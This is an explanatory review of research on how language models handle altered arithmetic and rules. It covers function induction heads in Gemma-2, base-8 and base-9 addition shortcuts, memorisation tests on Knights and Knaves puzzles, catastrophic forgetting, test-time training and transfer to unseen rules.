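If the function induction heads carry the +1, removing their contribution should return the model to ordinary addition. Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of all six heads with those the same heads produced on the ordinary prompt. Accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six randomly chosen heads made hardly any difference.

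Setting the heads' output to zero had the same result as this replacement. That helps rule out the possibility that the replacement worked by adding output that actively supports the ordinary answer, rather than just by removing the +1. When Ye and colleagues disabled the corresponding heads in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral-v0.1, those models also went back to ordinary addition.

The fall to 0% shows that the six heads are necessary, but not that they produce the whole effect. The altered examples had moved F by 8.43, and 7 was ahead by only 1.26, so losing about 15% of that movement would be enough to put 6 ahead again on an average sum. A stricter test keeps the circuit's 18 heads as they are and replaces the output of all the others. The circuit accounted for 78% of the movement, which left 6 slightly ahead. Adding six more heads raised this to 89%, enough to put 7 narrowly ahead, but two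 of those six fit none of the roles described above.

It is also unclear how one of the function induction heads receives information about the mismatch. This head is in layer 25, while the previous-token heads are in layers 29 to 38. Information can't flow backwards through the layers, so it must reach this head in some other way.

### How the heads share the work

To find out what each head contributes, Ye and colleagues also took its output from off-by-one addition and added it to an unrelated prompt such as "2=2, 3=", which the model would normally continue with 3. If the head carried the whole +1, the model should become more likely to answer 4.

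Each head did only part of this. One mainly promoted the next number up, another promoted every digit larger than the one given, and others suppressed the number itself or the one below it. The effects of the original six heads and three weaker ones added up to +1. In Llama-2, the combined effect was closer to +2, which may explain its low score.

Several heads changed their effect when the examples used a different rule, such as adding two or subtracting one, so they are more flexible than a stored "+1". The same heads also helped with two letter tasks. In one, the examples shifted every multiple-choice answer by one letter, so that A became B. In the other, they shifted each letter of the alphabet by two places. Disabling the six heads reduced accuracy to 12% on the first task and 36% on the second, and disabling all nine reduced it to about zero on both.

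A similar two-stage process occurs in classification. Ye and colleagues cite a study in which Halawi and colleagues gave models examples with systematically wrong labels. The models reached the true label in earlier layers and switched to the wrong one in later layers, partly because certain heads copied labels from the examples. Disabling those heads makes a model more truthful when its examples are wrong, but Ye and colleagues warn that this could also harm useful abilities, since function induction heads help with ciphers and base-8 sums.

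### The base-8 shortcut

A late correction can give the right answer in base 8 even if the model has no procedure for adding in that base. For example, 76 + 76 is 152 in base 10 and 174 in base 8, so a model that only knows decimal addition can get this sum right by adding 22 to its decimal answer.

*Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer* (2023), an earlier paper by Ye and other colleagues, reports a shortcut of this kind. A language model was given solved base-8 sums, without being told the base, and had to write an instruction for the task. Its instruction was to add the numbers as usual, then add 2 if both are below 50 and 22 otherwise. Prompts with shortcuts the model devised, like this one, led to 37% accuracy. Prompts that specified base-8 addition led to 17% at first and 28% after automatic revision. In these 2023 models, then, a prompt with a wrong rule could produce higher accuracy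 than one that correctly stated the right rule.

The correction that a sum really needs depends on its carries. A carry takes 8 away from the units column and adds 1 to the next column, and this 1 counts as 10 if we read the answer as a decimal number. The written answer is therefore 2 higher than the decimal sum. A carry out of the eights column makes it 20 higher in the same way. If u is 1 when the units column carries and 0 otherwise, and e does the same for the eights column, then

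base-8 answer = decimal sum + 2u + 20e.

| Sum | Base 10 | Base 8 | Correction needed | Always add 22 | Add 2 or 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 + 76 | 152 | 174 | 22 | 174 | 174 |
| 13 + 35 | 48 | 50 | 2 | 70 | 50 |
| 25 + 16 | 41 | 43 | 2 | 63 | 43 |
| 60 + 16 | 76 | 76 | 0 | 98 | 98 |
| 70 + 10 | 80 | 100 | 20 | 102 | 102 |

Always adding 22 works only for the first of these sums. For 60 + 16 it gives 98, which isn't a base-8 number because base 8 has no digit above 7. The two-part rule gets the first three right. Over all pairs of two-digit base-8 numbers, always adding 22 is right for 30% and the two-part rule for 39%. These scores could be mistaken for a partial understanding of base 8, but both rules fail whenever the units column doesn't carry.

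### What Gemma-2 does in base 8

Ye and colleagues put 32 solved base-8 addition problems before each question they gave Gemma-2. They used only problems whose answers had two digits in both base 8 and base 10, so the eights column never carried. Adding 22 to the base-10 answer was therefore never correct, and the model only had to decide whether to add 2.

They divided the sums into three cases by which digits of the decimal answer must change. If the units add up to less than 8, neither digit changes. If they add up to 8 or 9, both change, as when 48 becomes 50. If they add up to 10 or more, only the right-hand digit changes, as when 41 becomes 43. The table shows which digits Gemma-2 changed in 100 prompts for each case, with the correct behaviour in bold.

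| Total of the units | Example | Neither digit | Right only | Left only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 8 | 60 + 16 = 76 | **93** | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 or 9 | 13 + 35 = 50 | 68 | 0 | 16 | **16** |
| 10 or more | 25 + 16 = 43 | 83 | **14** | 0 | 0 |

The last row adds up to 97, so three answers presumably fit none of the descriptions. Gemma-2 made the right correction in only 30 of the 200 prompts that needed one. It also changed 7 of the 100 answers that were already right, sometimes by changing only the left-hand digit, which would turn 48 into 58.

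When Ye and colleagues disabled the six function induction heads, Gemma-2 gave the unchanged decimal answer in all 300 prompts. Its few successful corrections therefore depended on the same heads as off-by-one addition. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model can pick up a simple change such as +2 from the examples but has trouble learning when to apply it. Off-by-one addition avoids this difficulty because its correction is always the same.

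The model's accuracy depends heavily on the mixture of sums in the test. If the three cases were equally common, these rates would give Gemma-2 an accuracy of 41%, compared with 33% for a model that always added in base 10. If every eligible pair of numbers were equally likely, almost two thirds of the sums would need no correction, and the scores would be 65% and 64%. Gemma-2's accuracy would look better, but the examples would have added only about one point. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out sums with the same answer in both bases.

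So demonstrations can close part of a gap without giving the model a procedure for the new base. Even so, a late correction can be a valid way to add. The formula above works in base 8 if one checks both columns for carries, and in base 9 with corrections of 1 and 10, which turn the decimal answer to 27 + 62 into 89 + 1 + 10 = 100. Gemma-2's method falls short because it doesn't reliably make the corrections depend on the carries. To detect this, an experimenter has to report accuracy separately for sums with different carries.

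### Written steps and larger models

It isn't clear whether this explains the much larger gains that GPT-4 made with worked examples in 2023. Gemma-2's examples contained only sums and answers, and it had to answer immediately. Wu and colleagues' examples for GPT-4 spelt out each column. For 25 + 68 in base 11, for instance, the first step is to work out 5 + 8 = 12 and write down the 2, before moving on to the next column.

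A model that writes such steps could still apply a late correction to one column at a time. In base 11, 5 + 8 is written 12, one less than the decimal 13, and function induction can make that kind of change. Writing out the column sum also makes it easier to check for a carry. GPT-4 may have corrected decimal sums this way or followed a real base-11 procedure, and only an experiment on its internal computation could show which.

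Ye and colleagues studied small models and rules that shift an answer by a fixed amount, and they don't claim that the same heads handle every kind of rule. They focused on attention heads, although their early tests suggested that feed-forward layers matter too. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives further reason to examine those layers. In a test of small open models, disabling the feed-forward block in the same layer as the strongest induction head affected copying from the prompt at least as much as disabling the head. In a model with 70 million weights, the effect was 2.16 for the block and 1.41 for the head.

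Two other papers from 2026 support parts of this account in different settings. *Assign and Add* trained small transformers to add numbers that the prompt gave either directly or as the values of variables. The models used the same feed-forward module for the addition in both cases, much as Gemma-2 seems to keep its ordinary addition when the examples change the final answer. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* describes induction heads that match items by class rather than by identical token, which is another way a copying mechanism can become more general. Neither result shows whether leading models handle altered arithmetic the way Gemma-2 does.

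Researchers also don't know how a model acquires function induction. Ye and colleagues tried to produce it by training three-layer transformers from scratch, with five examples before each sum. A model trained only on ordinary addition scored 98.3% on it and 0.7% on off-by-one addition. When half of the training prompts followed the off-by-one rule, the model scored 53.7% on ordinary sums and 42.3% on off-by-one sums, so it had not learnt to infer from the examples which rule applied.

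In a third version, half of the training prompts used ordinary addition and half added two to every sum. The model scored 16.0% and 10.6% on these rules, but 75.7% on off-by-one addition, which it had not been trained on. Ye and colleagues think it had averaged the two rules, so that after seeing 1+1=2 and 1+1=4 in training, it tended to answer 3. If the test had included only off-by-one sums, the model would have appeared to learn the rule from the prompt.

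## Fine-tuning on the altered rule

Fine-tuning usually makes a model very accurate on problems like those in its training data, but this accuracy doesn't show that the model has learnt the rule. In a 2023 experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, and it still failed on numbers longer than those in its training data. In a 2024 experiment, models memorised many logic puzzles but also became better at solving new ones. Both experiments trained models on ordinary rules. Experiments that fine-tune a model on an altered version of a familiar task appear to be rare.

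### How to build a recovery experiment

An experiment in base 9 needs training sums, test sums that the model hasn't seen, and a second test in base 10. A short program can generate the sums with their answers. For rules that are harder to program, a language model can write the problems. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Gemini 2.5 Pro created test problems by identifying a central rule in an ordinary problem, replacing it with an invented one, and writing a new problem and solution. Training on such problems would require checking the solutions carefully, because the model would also learn any mistakes in them.

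Two-digit sums, which Wu and colleagues used for testing, are a poor choice for training. Base 9 has only 72 two-digit numbers, which give 72² = 5,184 possible sums, and 3,924 of those have a different answer in base 10. A few thousand training examples would cover most of them. Even the remaining sums may not be new to the model, since a model that has memorised 27 + 62 can probably answer 62 + 27. Three-digit numbers give 419,904 sums, which leaves plenty for testing, provided both orders of a sum go into the same set.

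The amount of training depends on the number of examples and the number of passes through them. With 1,000 examples in batches of eight, one pass updates the weights 125 times. Published experiments have used as few as four examples and as many as 1.8 million. Some made three passes and others made 50 or more. Two models may reach the same final accuracy, one after 50 updates and the other after 5,000, so an experimenter who cares about the speed of recovery has to test each model at several points during training.

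The training text can contain answers alone or answers with steps. A model trained on answers alone has to find a method that produces them, and it may learn a shortcut. Written steps give it the method, so its success is weaker evidence of what it could do before fine-tuning.

Training a second copy of the model on the same number of base-10 sums also helps. If its base-9 accuracy rises too, part of the gain comes from practice with the format of the questions. The final tests should include sums longer than those in the training data, with results reported separately for sums with different carries.

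### Few direct tests

*Exploring the Hidden Reasoning Process of Large Language Models by Misleading Them* (2025) is the closest match to this design. It redefines the four basic operations of arithmetic and fine-tunes models on expressions that follow the new definitions. One rule replaces each digit from 1 to 8 with the next digit up, replaces 9 with 1, and leaves 0 unchanged, so 22 × 3 = 66 becomes 33 × 4 = 77. The test questions are word problems and pictures, which the training data didn't include, so memorised expressions alone would help little.

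However, this rule only renames the digits. A model could translate the question into ordinary digits, multiply as usual and translate the answer back. Wu and colleagues could not rule out the same shortcut in their logic task. Base 9 is a stricter test because columns carry at nine instead of ten.

Work on the other altered tasks mostly leaves the rule unchanged or doesn't train on the change. *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* (2024) fine-tuned Pythia, a family of open models, in bases 10, 100 and 1000, but bases 100 and 1000 only group decimal digits in twos and threes. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) studied ciphers through prompts rather than training. Two papers on a card game, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) and *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), trained models on some values for the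 face cards and tested them on others, which measures transfer to a new rule rather than recovery on the trained one.

*The Position Curse* (2026) comes closer, with a test on list positions. Python can count from the front of a list or, with negative numbers, from the back. Qwen3.5-4B answered 93% of the front-counting questions correctly and 17% of the back-counting ones. After the researchers trained a low-rank adapter on list positions, the scores rose to 99% and 71%. If we treat counting from the back as the altered task, the adapter closed 71% of the original gap without lowering accuracy on the familiar version. But both ways of counting are ordinary Python, so the model had no old rule to override.

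Chess gives some idea of how much data a model needs to learn unfamiliar rules. In *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data* (2024), a model with 125 million weights proposed legal moves almost perfectly after fine-tuning on a million examples from ordinary games. A model that already plays chess should need far fewer examples to learn that knights and bishops have swapped places. If it needed nearly as many, that would suggest its knowledge of the ordinary game helps little. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) doesn't show how many examples such a model needs, because it tested a model on a chess variant without training it on that variant.

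### Memorising puzzles while learning to solve them

In Knights and Knaves puzzles, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. In an example from *Logic-RL* (2025), Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight. Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Oliver is telling the truth, Zoey must be a knave. If he is lying, she must also be one, because otherwise his statement would be true. Zoey's statement is therefore false, so Oliver is a knight.

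Now suppose Zoey says instead that at least one of them is a knight. Oliver's statement still makes her a knave, so her new claim is false and Oliver must be a knave too. The method is the same, but a memorised answer is now wrong. In general, if Bᵢ means that person i is truthful and Sᵢ is that person's statement, a solution has to satisfy

(B₁ ⇔ S₁) ∧ (B₂ ⇔ S₂) ∧ … ∧ (B_N ⇔ S_N).

In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) generated puzzles with two to eight people. Apart from OpenAI's o1, none of the 17 models they tested solved more than 70% of the two-person puzzles or 11% of the eight-person ones. They then fine-tuned Llama-3 8B and GPT-4o-mini separately for each number of people, usually on 1,000 puzzles. They trained Llama for 50 passes over the data and GPT-4o-mini for five.

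GPT-4o-mini came close to solving all of its easier training puzzles, both when the data gave only answers and when it included steps. To find out how much of this was memory, Xie and colleagues made small changes to the puzzles and calculated a memorisation score,

LiMem = Acc × (1 − CR),

where Acc is the share of puzzles the model solves and CR is the share of those that it still solves after the change. If a model solves 950 of 1,000 puzzles, but only 450 of these after the change, its score is (950 − 450)/1,000 = 0.5.

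Scores on the eight-person training puzzles were about 0.5. An unreliable model can score above zero without memorising anything, but it is unlikely to score this high. If it solves each version of a puzzle independently with probability p, its expected score is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Changes to the logic also reduced performance more than most changes to the wording, such as unusual names or a different order of statements.

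The change of wording that lowered accuracy by far the most defined knights as liars and knaves as truthful, which amounts to altering a rule. The fine-tuned models solved almost none of these puzzles. Guessing would solve one in eight puzzles with three people, so a score near zero suggests that the models kept the ordinary definition. Xie and colleagues think the models may associate knights with honesty. Since the training data used only the ordinary definition, the result shows that practice on the default task doesn't close the gap. Testing fine-tuning as a remedy would require training the models on puzzles that use the altered definition.

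The models had nevertheless learnt more than the training answers. As Llama's training went on, its memorisation score rose, but it failed a smaller share of the changed versions of puzzles it had solved. The score rose because it also grows with the share of puzzles solved. For example, a model that solves 20% of the puzzles and fails the changed versions of 80% of those scores 0.16. If it later solves all the puzzles and fails half of the changed versions, it scores 0.5, although it has become more consistent.

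The best evidence of learning comes from a larger training set. After fine-tuning on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with only their answers, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. Random guessing would solve one in 256. There are about 10²⁴ possible puzzles of this size, so memorised answers can't explain the gain. Training on puzzles with one number of people also generally improved performance on puzzles with other numbers of people.

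Fine-tuning on written steps usually helped more than fine-tuning on answers alone when there were 10,000 training puzzles, but Llama struggled to learn from steps with 1,000 or fewer. GPT-4o-mini improved even when the steps were out of order or one was wrong, though it learnt more slowly and ended with lower accuracy than it did with correct steps in order.

Llama also improved when every training answer was at least partly wrong. Xie and colleagues suggest that it learnt from the correct parts of each answer. But if they were equally likely to reverse any number of identities from one to five, about 60% of the identities in the five-person answers were wrong, so some of the gain may come from learning how to set out an answer. GPT-4o-mini did not improve on five-person data when all the answers were wrong, but it could still improve when no more than half were wrong.

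Later work suggests that the balance between memorising and learning depends on the kind of training. *Logic-RL* compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions. At similar memorisation scores, reinforcement learning produced much higher accuracy on new puzzles than fine-tuning did. However, the researchers kept only the shortest correct solutions for fine-tuning, which may have put it at a disadvantage by teaching the model to reason too briefly.

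*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) found a similar difference in questions about what characters in a story believe or want. The researchers made small changes that reversed the right answer, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". These changes lowered accuracy by 17 and 14 points in two tests after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers, but by only 8 and 5 points after reinforcement learning.

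### Multiplication inside and outside the trained range

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) used far more data in *Faith and Fate*, fine-tuning GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. The problems included sizes such as three digits by three and two by four, and some of each size were kept for testing. Without fine-tuning, ChatGPT solved 55% of three-by-three multiplications and GPT-4 solved 59%.

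GPT-3 became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it was trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. When trained on written steps, it was again almost perfect within the trained range and failed completely outside it. Much longer training didn't help either. Dziri and colleagues spent $50,000 on 60 passes through the data with answers alone, and $40,000 on 40 passes with steps.

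They are right that small errors accumulate over the steps of a long calculation, but this can't easily explain such a sudden drop. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine single-digit products, and multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16. If a model solved 99% of the smaller problems and made errors at the same rate per product on the larger ones, it would still solve about 98% of them. GPT-3 must have relied on something that didn't work for longer numbers.

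Dziri and colleagues looked for shortcuts by measuring how much a part X of the question reveals about a digit Y of the answer:

RelativeIG(Y, X) = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y).

H(Y) is the entropy of the digit, and H(Y | X) is the entropy that remains once X is known. The result is 1 if X determines the digit and 0 if X gives no information about it. The last digits of two factors determine the last digit of their product. For example, 7 × 49 ends in 3 because 7 × 9 = 63 does. The leading digits of the factors also give a good deal of information about the leading digit of the product. GPT-3 learnt both patterns, so it could get the first and last digits of an answer right without doing the whole multiplication.

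In the Pythia experiments, when multiplication failed on longer numbers, the beginning and end of the answer were also right while the middle was gibberish. A base-9 experiment could have the same problem, because the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and there are just 81 pairs of those to memorise. Scoring each digit separately would show whether a fine-tuned model had learnt more than the last digit.

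Later results make the failure look less general. The fine-tuned Pythia models extended multiplication to at least one length they had not practised, whereas models trained from scratch never did. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings*, GPT-5 multiplied almost perfectly at its highest reasoning setting, though not at its lowest. In *Sketchpad* (2026), a small model with an arithmetic adapter passed all 2,446 checks of its procedures, which included multiplication. None of these experiments repeated the training that Dziri and colleagues gave GPT-3, so the same training might still fail in the same way today.

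### The same examples in the prompt or in the weights

Comparisons between prompting and fine-tuning are often unfair because fine-tuning uses more examples. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information through prompting and through fine-tuning. One dataset described two groups of fictional celebrities. Sentences about the first group always put the name before the description, while sentences about the second group used both orders. In the test, the model had to give the name that matched each description from the first group. With all the sentences in its prompt, the model was right nearly every time. After fine-tuning on them, it was almost always wrong, because it tended to choose names that had come at the end of other training sentences.

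Those examples are facts, but a preliminary experiment tested an invented procedure that resembles differentiation, the operation from calculus. The procedure turns bˣ into xᵇ and log_b(x) into log_b(log_b(x)). In ordinary calculus, the derivative of a product uv is u·dv + v·du. Under the invented rule, the result is v·u + du·dv, so

log₃₉(x) · 64ˣ becomes 64ˣ · log₃₉(x) + log₃₉(log₃₉(x)) · x⁶⁴.

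The training examples showed each type of function, and the test examples combined these types in new ways. With only a few examples, the model generally did better when they were in the prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them. As the number of examples increased, accuracy rose with fine-tuning but hardly changed with prompting.

These results are hard to interpret because Lampinen and colleagues scored responses by how much of the text matched the right answer. A response that only swapped the two factors and left out the rest would have earned considerable credit, so a fairly high score doesn't prove that the model could carry out the procedure. They also used just three training sets for each number of examples.

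Prompting doesn't always beat fine-tuning either. On some tests of factual inference, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse with the data in its prompt than after fine-tuning. Combining the two methods helped both models. Lampinen and colleagues prompted a model to write out what followed from the training data, then added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. This worked better than ordinary fine-tuning and, in many cases, better than prompting.

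### Training on a handful of examples at test time

Test-time training also combines fine-tuning with demonstrations. It temporarily updates the model's weights using the demonstrations for one task, then puts the same demonstrations in the prompt. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) describes how to get enough training data from so few examples.

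Suppose someone has eight solved base-9 sums. Seven go into a practice prompt as demonstrations, and the eighth becomes the question. Leaving out a different sum each time gives eight practice problems, and reordering the demonstrations gives many more. A few updates on these problems train a low-rank adapter. The model then answers the real question with the adapter in place and all eight sums in its prompt.

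Akyürek and colleagues tried this on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles in which pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule. They made more training puzzles by rotating or flipping the grids or swapping colours. A Llama-3 model with 8 billion weights, already trained on other grid puzzles, improved from 18.3% to 47.1%. The method reached 53.0% with another group's model, and about 62% when a system that writes programs was added, close to the human average of 60.2%. These results are from 2024, and OpenAI's o3 has since scored 82.8% on the same puzzles.

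Every ARC puzzle has a new rule, so the gain doesn't show that test-time training can override an old one. BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 more ordinary reasoning tasks, is a little closer to the problem of altered rules. With ten examples per task, test-time training raised accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8%. Training the model on each of the ten question-answer pairs separately, without demonstrations in the prompts, raised it to only 51.5%. Most of the benefit therefore came from practice in using demonstrations rather than from memorising the answers.

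The method helped most with matching brackets but lowered accuracy on true-or-false logical expressions from 85.7% to 80.4%. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that it suits tasks with a regular structure better than step-by-step calculation. Addition in base 9 has a regular structure but also requires step-by-step calculation, so these results don't show how well the method would work there. The training examples also contained no written steps, and including them might help with calculation.

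### Whether the ordinary rule survives

A model that has learnt base 9 may still be able to add in base 10 when asked, or may have lost the ability. Asking it for 27 + 62 in three ways can distinguish the main possibilities.

| Question | Switches by instruction | Base 9 becomes the default | Base 10 is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| In base 10 | 89 | 89 | 100 |
| In base 9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No base named | 89 | 100 | 100 |

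A test whose prompts always state the base would not detect the difference between the first two outcomes. That difference matters to a user who types a sum without stating the base.

Researchers have long known that new training can erase old knowledge. *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer* (Ruiz-Garcia, 2021) describes an early demonstration by McCloskey and Cohen, who taught a neural network two groups of addition problems, one after the other. The network rapidly lost the first group as it learnt the second. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), a model that could add three-digit numbers became worse at it after training on four-digit sums alone, so the researchers included the shorter sums in the new training data. For the same reason, an experimenter could mix base-10 sums into base-9 training.

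Tests of general ability may not detect the damage. *Learning Mathematical Rules with Large Language Models* (2024) reports only a small drop on general tests after fine-tuning on an ordinary rule of algebra. In *Sketchpad*, an early arithmetic adapter changed the usual measure of how well the model predicts plain text by only 0.65%, but accuracy on an instruction-following test fell by 16.4 points. Neither kind of test would show whether a model trained on base 9 still added correctly in base 10.

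Mixing old and new examples may also fail to teach a model when each rule applies. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested this with altered facts. For example, if Paris were in Italy, the Eiffel Tower would be in Italy too, but if New York were in Canada, the tower would still be in France. They taught small transformers invented facts and then fine-tuned them on questions of both kinds. The models soon learnt to repeat whatever the premise mentioned and never did well when the premise was irrelevant, although such questions were as common in the training data as the other types.

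The models learnt a new answer format perfectly in a separate test, so fine-tuning itself was not the problem. Accuracy on all types of question approached 100% when the original training included the altered examples from the start. Marking those examples made learning faster, which suggests that a clear signal helps a model keep the two sets of facts apart.

GPT-4o had the opposite difficulty and relied too much on its existing knowledge. After fine-tuning on 160 examples with written reasoning, it answered about 90% of questions correctly when the premise added new information, up from 60–75%. When the premise contradicted its existing knowledge, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing and improved only slightly. But some of these questions lack a clear answer. For example, one premise is that heavy rain makes deserts expand, and the question is whether rain then helps cacti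 grow.

A removable adapter avoids the risk of permanently damaging the model. *Sketchpad* multiplies the adapter's contribution by a number g, making each adapted matrix W + gBA. Setting g to 0 gives exactly the original model's output, and setting it to 1 lets the model use what the adapter has learnt. The researchers also trained the adapter to stay close to the original model's behaviour, which kept the drop in scores on three general tests to about 1.5 points even with the adapter on.

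The model still has to use the adapter at the right moments. In one version of *Sketchpad*, the original model writes the prose and decides when to call the adapter for a calculation. It called the adapter in 81% of the cases that required a calculation. A base-9 adapter would leave base-10 addition intact while it was off, but the model would still answer 89 whenever it didn't call the adapter for a base-9 question.

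## Transfer from trained rules to rules never seen

A model that adds correctly in base 9 after fine-tuning may have learnt nothing beyond base 9. Experimenters can measure how far the training transfers by testing the model on tasks increasingly unlike the training data, from new base-9 sums to rules unrelated to number bases. Published experiments cover parts of this range and suggest that models handle new cases of a trained rule well, and that training on many rules helps with new rules of a similar kind. There is much less evidence that such training helps a model override a familiar rule.

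### A ladder of tests

Suppose a model is trained on base-9 sums with numbers of up to three digits. Each test in the table is further from the training data than the one above it.

| Test | Example | What success rules out |
|---|---|---|
| New sums chosen at random | A sum missing from the training data, though similar sums are present | Recall of whole answers |
| A block of neighbouring sums | Every sum of two numbers between 400 and 500, all left out of training | Copying from nearly identical sums |
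| Longer numbers | Six-digit sums in base 9 | A method tied to the trained lengths |
| A new value of the same parameter | Sums in base 11 | A store of base-9 column sums |
| A different kind of rule | A programming language that counts from 1 | A skill limited to number bases |

The order isn't strict. A model might add two-digit numbers in base 11 and still fail on six-digit numbers in base 9, because a longer calculation gives it more chances to make a mistake. The model also has to be tested before fine-tuning, because a good score in base 11 isn't evidence of transfer if it could already add in base 11.

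Wrong answers can also show which base a model defaults to, if the experimenter picks sums whose answers differ between bases. The sum 27 + 65 is 103 in base 9, 92 in base 10 and 91 in base 11. A model that answers 92 when asked for base 11 has gone back to its original default of base 10, while one that answers 103 has acquired base 9 as a new default from its fine-tuning. The sum 27 + 62 would be less useful, because its answer is 89 in both base 10 and base 11.

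The two card-game papers that changed the face cards' values test a new setting of the same parameter. None of the experiments below does this with number bases, although several use base 9.

### Filling in a missing block of sums

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, tested whether models can solve sums without having seen similar ones. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model with 124 million weights, on five tasks that included ordinary addition and addition in base 9. For ordinary addition, they took all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, about 10,000 sums, and left out of training the 441 in which both numbers are from 40 to 60. These sums form a square on a chart with one number along each axis.

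When the researchers instead chose 70% of the sums at random for training, GPT-2 got all the others right. It did worse when the square was left out, even though it then trained on more than 95% of the sums. It solved sums near the edge of the square but failed on those in the middle, which left a hole in the chart. A smaller square, with a side of 10, produced no hole. GPT-2 apparently worked out answers from similar sums, and the training data had none close enough to those in the middle of the larger square.

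After being trained to write out each column, GPT-2 could now solve 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48, which needs the column sum 4 + 4 + 1. The training data left out every sum in which both tens digits are 4. GPT-2 could still learn 4 + 4 from units columns, but nothing is ever carried into a units column, so it had never seen 4 + 4 + 1. It had evidently stored each column sum as a separate fact and could not work this one out by adding 1 to 4 + 4.

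Hu and colleagues call this case-based rather than rule-based reasoning, but that label is debatable under their own definition. They count a model as rule-based if it needs only a finite set of basic facts that a reasonable training set can cover. Column addition needs 200 such facts, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry, and an ordinary training set easily covers them. The missing square happened to remove a few of these facts from the training data. GPT-2's method with written steps was therefore much more general than its method without them, even though it failed this test.

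Larger models lost less accuracy on the square of sums left out of training, at least when they had already learnt from ordinary text. When the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama-2 from scratch on base-9 sums, it solved 30.2% of the sums in the missing square, compared with 92% of the test sums after a random split. When they started from the pretrained Llama-2, there was no clear drop in accuracy on the square. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on base-9 sums with both numbers below 700, leaving out a square that held 18.5% of the data. It solved 97.5% of the missing sums, while a version trained on a random 70% of the data solved 99.98% of its test sums.

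Hu and colleagues take GPT-3.5's errors as further evidence of case-based reasoning. Its error rate in the missing square was more than a hundred times higher than after a random split. But the square was very large, and the model still answered nearly all the problems in it correctly, which it could not have done by only copying from nearby training examples. Hu and colleagues' general claim about how transformers do arithmetic fits GPT-2 much better than GPT-3.5.

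After fine-tuning on base-9 sums, pretrained Llama-2 solved 91.9% of problems with four-digit numbers, 74.1% with five digits and 51.5% with six. If its error rate per column had stayed at the four-digit level, it would have solved about 90% with five digits and 88% with six. So part of its method must have depended on the length of the numbers, although the method clearly carried over to longer numbers to some extent.

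The notation mattered as well. When the researchers replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, so that 1 + 8 = 10 became B + I = BA, Llama-2 again learnt its training sums almost perfectly, but the hole came back. The rule was the same as before, so the model's success with ordinary digits must have depended partly on what it already knew about them. The test is demanding because the model has to work out each letter's value from the sums alone. Listing the letters' values in the prompt would show whether that was the difficulty.

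### Reciting the rule at every step

Hu and colleagues thought that written steps fail to teach a rule because they show what happens in each column but not why. The model has to infer from a line such as "7 + 6 + 0 = 3" that the 0 is a carry and that the 1 of 13 goes to the next column. Their remedy, rule-following fine-tuning, puts a short Python program for addition in the prompt. In its answer, the model copies each line of the program before carrying it out, then writes down how the variables changed.

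To add 27 and 65 in base 10, for example, the program takes the last digits, 7 and 5. The model copies the line "total=digit1+digit2+carry" and fills in 7 + 5 + 0 = 12. Further lines divide 12 by 10, keep the remainder, 2, and carry the quotient, 1. The program repeats these lines for 2 and 6, which gives 2 + 6 + 1 = 9, so the answer is 92.

The training sums used numbers of one to five digits, and the tests used longer numbers. The table shows the percentage of sums that two sizes of Llama-2 solved.

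| Model | 6 digits | 7 digits | 8 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 99.6 | 99.4 | 96.2 | 90.1 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion weights | 99.3 | 97.8 | 97.0 | 89.8 |

The paper is inconsistent about the smaller model. Its text gives 91.1% on nine digits, and it describes the training set as about 500,000 sums in one place and 150,000 in others. The larger model needed only 20,000 sums. When fine-tuned on written steps without the program, the smaller model scored below 40% on nine digits.

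GPT-3.5 learnt from far less data. After four passes through 100 sums, it averaged over 95% on 12-digit addition across five runs. With 100 sums in the ordinary written-steps format it did much worse, and even 5,000 of those did not match that score. One hundred sums are hardly enough to teach a model to add, so GPT-3.5 probably learnt a format that let it use what it already knew about addition.

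When the fine-tuned models failed, they had usually found the right rule, by choosing the correct line of the program, but then carried it out wrongly. For example, they occasionally removed two items from a list when the instruction was to remove only the last. These errors became more common as the numbers grew, perhaps because the transcripts became very long.

Most of these results concern ordinary addition, so they measure transfer to longer inputs on the default task. In a smaller experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 100 base-9 sums of up to five digits and tested it on sums of 6 to 15 digits. Rule-following again did significantly better than written steps or answers alone. This is encouraging for the altered task, but training and testing used the same base.

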